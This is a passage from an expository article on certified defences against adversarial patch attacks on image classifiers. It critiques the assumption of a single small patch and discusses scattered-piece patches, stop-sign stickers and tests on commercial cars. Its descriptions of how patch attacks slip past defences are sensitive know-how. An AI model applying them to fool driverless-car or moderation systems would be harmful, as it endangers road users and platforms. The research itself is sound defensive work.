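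Which of the remaining answers is right depends on what the system is for. In a photo library, if a dog has replaced the cat in a picture, "dog" is the useful label. A stop sign covered by a poster of a speed limit sign is still a stop sign, and a car should stop at it. But neither a driver nor a classifier could know this from the picture alone, so the car would need another source, such as a map or an earlier photograph of the junction.

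## Why most defences assume one small patch

The logical limits on recovery and detection are far above the patch sizes in most tests, so they do not explain why researchers keep to a single patch covering 1 to 3% of the image. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 17 certified defences in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* and listed the focus on one small patch among four major limitations of the field. They could name only three works with a meaningful certified result against two patches, and five with such a result against a patch covering more than 10% of the image. PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker, a defence for object detectors, were on both lists.

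Papers on patch defences state or imply five reasons for the assumption.

| Reason | What it would justify | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers used the same setting | One small patch | Habit |
| Checking several pieces takes too long | A single piece | Engineering limit for two or three pieces; mathematical for dozens, if the defence tries every combination |
| Tolerating larger patches costs accuracy | A small patch | Mathematical for votes on bands; otherwise depends mostly on the network |
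| A real attacker would use one sticker | One small patch | Factual claim about attackers |
| The object must remain recognisable | A small patch | Mathematical once nothing in the image identifies the object |

### Comparing results with earlier papers

PatchCleanser (Xiang et al.) states that the single-square setting "enables a performance comparison with prior works" and is already very difficult, because the attacker chooses the patch's content and position and knows the defence. PATCHCURE (Xiang et al.) calls the one-region threat model widely used and cites eight earlier papers. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) focuses on one patch because it is "a popular setting in prior work", and cites seven earlier papers.

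A shared test lets readers compare a new defence with older ones at the same patch size, and the 2023 survey has a public leaderboard for this purpose. Researchers can include the standard test for comparison and still add others, as the PatchCleanser paper does with separate results for two patches and for thousands of rectangles.

Researchers also keep testing one patch because most earlier work did, and a result for four patches would have few others to compare with. Three of the survey's four authors later wrote the PATCHCURE paper. It cites the survey, but its main tests still use one patch, and the results for two patches are in an appendix.

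Researchers assumed fixed limits on the attacker before patch defences existed. Xiang et al. point out that defences against faint changes to every pixel also need to know in advance how large the changes may be. Attack designers also set such limits. He et al. let DorPatch and the attacks they compared it with cover the same share of the image, partly to make the comparison fair.

Some new methods depend on the assumption that there is only one patch. Jacob and colleagues' method protects classifiers that name several objects in one image. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a dog, and applies an existing certified defence to each. This works against several patches if the existing defence does. But the method also has a stronger guarantee that holds only for a single patch, because it relies on the fact that one patch cannot be in two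 places at once.

For example, suppose a patch on the left of a photograph could hide the dog and a patch on the right could hide the car, but no single position could hide both. An attacker with one patch can remove at most one of the two labels, so the defence can guarantee that at least one remains, but an attacker with two patches can remove both.

Xiang and colleagues call for research on relaxing the need for an advance estimate of the patch's size and shape in their defence, PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues leave unknown patch sizes to future work. ObjectSeeker shows that at least part of the problem can be solved. According to the survey, it was the first certified masking defence that did not require the patch's size or shape in advance, and it lowered performance on clean images by less than 1%. However, its certificates concern patches that hide objects from a detector, which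 is a different task from classification.

### The cost of checking several pieces

Even against one patch, the best certified defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. According to the survey, this may keep them out of driverless cars, which have to react immediately. With PatchCleanser's 36 masks, allowing for a second piece multiplies the number of masked images to check by about 94, and allowing for a third multiplies it by another 33.

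A computer 100 times as fast could check an image against two pieces in the time it now takes for one. Xiang and colleagues expect better hardware and lighter networks to make the defence faster, and they note that several graphics cards can process the masked copies in parallel. For video, they suggest running the defence on only some frames.

The standard masks can't handle a patch like DorPatch, which can have about 30 pieces. Even 18 pieces would require all 36 masks at once, which would hide the whole image. With masks as small as DorPatch's 7-pixel pieces, two sets of 30 would hide at most 6% of the photograph, but there are more than 10^198 ways to place those 60 masks, too many for any computer to check.

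This calculation applies only to defences that try every combination. Randomized ablation takes no longer when the same number of changed pixels is split into more pieces, although its guarantees on ImageNet are weak. A practical guarantee against scattered pieces may therefore require a better proof technique. The survey found that all 17 defences relied on just three techniques: bounds on the network's internal values, small receptive fields and masking. It suggests that the next breakthrough may need a new technique.

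They also propose a possible starting point: every pixel in a receptive field can in theory affect the feature computed from it, but in practice most of the influence comes from a smaller area. A proof that accounted for this smaller area could help most against scattered pieces, which touch many receptive fields but cover little of each. According to the survey, nobody has yet turned this observation into a certificate. The difficulty is that an attacker can choose extreme pixel values, for which the usual pattern of influence may not hold.

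### Larger patches and accuracy

Defences that vote on small regions do face this conflict, which the survey calls fundamental and "seemingly unresolvable". They labelled about 50 to 70% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, while good undefended networks exceeded 80%. With a loss of 10 points or more, a car would misjudge many more scenes even when no attacker is present. Voting on bands also has a fixed limit on patch size, which a better network cannot remove.

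When configured for a square patch covering a quarter of the image, the masking defence PatchCleanser still labelled more than 80% of clean photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy fell to 20.5%.

Allowing for more patch shapes did not reduce PatchCleanser's clean accuracy. In tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy was 85.4% when the defence allowed for any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, and 84.2% when it allowed only for a square. He et al. argue that masks cannot be very large without significantly reducing clean accuracy. PatchCleanser's results suggest that a single mask has little effect on clean accuracy until it covers well over a quarter of the image.

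Certified accuracy falls as patches get larger, but this does not justify leaving large patches out of the tests. A user learns more from a certified accuracy of 20.5% for large patches than from a paper that tests no patch larger than 3% of the image.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, call it unrealistic to expect the defender to know the patch size. Their method estimates the size from the image itself:

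1. Start with a mask that covers at least a quarter of the image, and try it in every position.
2. If the label at some position stays the same when a second mask of the same size is added anywhere, conclude that the mask is at least as large as the patch.
3. Shrink the mask and repeat until no position gives a stable, correct label. The patch size must then lie between the last two mask sizes.
4. Pass this estimate to an existing certified defence.

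The search assumes that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. It can therefore underestimate the size of a weaker patch, even though the assumption sounds like the worst case for the defender. If a patch stops working once a mask covers half of it, a mask smaller than the patch will produce a stable label. The certificate from the last step would then cover only patches smaller than the real one.

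The method also assumes that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image. Yang and colleagues chose this limit partly because, they say, existing defences can do little against larger patches. They cite PatchCleanser's low certified accuracy at that size and the limit on voting with bands. This is a sensible way to choose where a search should start, but it bases an assumption about the attacker on a limit of the defences, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

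### How realistic is a single sticker?

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) write in a survey that researchers developed patches because earlier kinds of attack could be physically infeasible or require resources, such as training data, that attackers find hard to obtain. This argument supports limiting the area an attacker controls, but it does not imply that the area is one small square.

Many physical attacks do not fit that description. He and colleagues identify an adversarial eyeglass frame as the first physical attack designed with full access to the network. Its wearer could avoid recognition or pass as someone else. The frame is a single connected piece with a small area, but it is wide. If it measures 120 by 40 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph of a face, the smallest square containing it covers 29% of the image. A certificate against a square covering 2% of the image would not apply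 to the frame, even if the frame took up less than 2%.

Other researchers have attacked face recognition by changing the position and angle of ordinary stickers, and have attacked lane detection with a dirty-looking patch on the road. Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on a stop sign, and the adversarial clothes that Zhang and colleagues tested covered most of the wearer's body.

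A patch also takes up more of the image as a car approaches it, which is why the survey criticises small fixed patch sizes. Halving the distance doubles the patch's width and quadruples its area, so a sticker that covers 2% of the image at 20 metres covers 8% at 10 metres and 32% at 5 metres, if all of it remains in view. Many systems avoid this growth by first cutting out the sign and scaling it to a fixed size. The sticker then covers about the same share of the sign at every distance. If that share were a tenth, it would always exceed the usual test sizes.

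A patch in several pieces takes more work than a single piece. In their test with printed street signs, He and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to set up DorPatch and 5 minutes for a compact patch. Most of the 30 minutes went to cutting out the pieces and other preparation, which an attacker could do at home. Attaching the pieces to the sign took one or two minutes. The researchers conclude that "physical patches are not restricted by spatial boundaries", although they tested only two flat pictures.

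He and colleagues give a better reason for limiting the total area. Covering an entire surface is practical on a flat, stationary object, but difficult on an uneven or living one, such as a face. This supports some limit on size, although the clothing study shows that patterned fabric can cover most of a moving body.

### Tests on commercial cars

Most physical attacks in research papers target a network that the researchers can inspect. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead tested attacks meant to hide signs from the recognition systems of four commercial car models. They tested 30 combinations, with three runs each, and 28 combinations failed. Both successes (a rate of 6.7%) involved one car's recognition of stop signs.

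Part of the explanation is a design feature called spatial memorization. Once the system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's location and keeps reporting the sign even if later detection fails. To hide a sign, a patch therefore has to work almost continuously as the car approaches. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 95% of frames, each frame is independent, and one correct recognition is enough for the system to store the sign. The patch would hide the sign in all 30 frames of a 30-frame approach only 21% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since a patch that works in one frame probably works in the next, but the example shows how a high success rate on single images can become a low one on the road.

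The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the cars moving at 5 mph. The good light and slow movement may have helped the attacks by giving the camera a clear view of the patch. But the low speed may also have hindered them by giving the system more chances to recognise the sign and remember it. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 2 seconds at 30 mph.

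The results are good evidence that published attacks are less dangerous to complete systems than to isolated classifiers. But they only weakly support the single-sticker assumption, because they do not show that an attack with several pieces is less realistic than one with a single piece. They also do not establish how often a patch could make a car read one sign as another. Memory might help that kind of attack if the system remembered a wrong reading from a few frames.

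The 2023 survey raises the same issue for defences. It asks whether a guarantee would be easier to obtain for a whole vehicle than for a classifier, because the vehicle has other sources of information, such as depth measurements, or harder, because the system is more complex. It also calls for tests with manufacturers to find out how much delay and loss of accuracy would be acceptable in a real vehicle. Such tests could also show which patch sizes and arrangements matter on the road.

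### Attacks on image files

Some attackers don't need to print anything. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes physical attacks, which alter the object or interfere with the camera, from digital attacks, which act at a different stage of the recognition process. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who adds a patch to a picture to get it past a social media platform's content moderation.

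An attacker who edits an image file can place thirty pieces as easily as one. They don't have to cut anything out or worry about lighting and viewing angle, and each piece can be as small as a pixel. Physical effort is therefore no reason to assume a single patch in content moderation, or in any other system that accepts files from strangers.

An attacker who can edit the whole image file does not need a patch and can instead make faint changes to every pixel, so even a guarantee against several patches would be too narrow. A limit on how much of the image a patch can cover describes a digital attacker only if something protects the rest of the picture, for instance if the attacker controls only an advertisement or logo that someone else inserts into it. The defender may then know the region's size and position in advance, which makes the problem much easier than the standard one.

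### Keeping the object recognisable

Yang and colleagues also justify limiting patches to a quarter of the image by noting that some objects in the common datasets are smaller than that. This is a sound reason for some limit on size, because a patch that large could hide such an object completely, and no classifier could then be expected to identify it.

However, this does not justify a limit of 2% or 3% of the image. People in Kassaw and colleagues' experiment still named 80% of the objects correctly when more than half of each was hidden. The share of the image is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because a 2% patch can completely cover a distant bird, while a 25% patch may leave most of a bus in view. Researchers could instead limit the share of the object that the patch covers, or report results separately for images in which the object remains visible. They would need the outline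 of each object, which ordinary classification labels do not provide.

The need to keep the object recognisable also doesn't justify assuming that the patch is a single piece. A person can still read a street sign in a photograph when thirty small pieces together cover 3% of the image.
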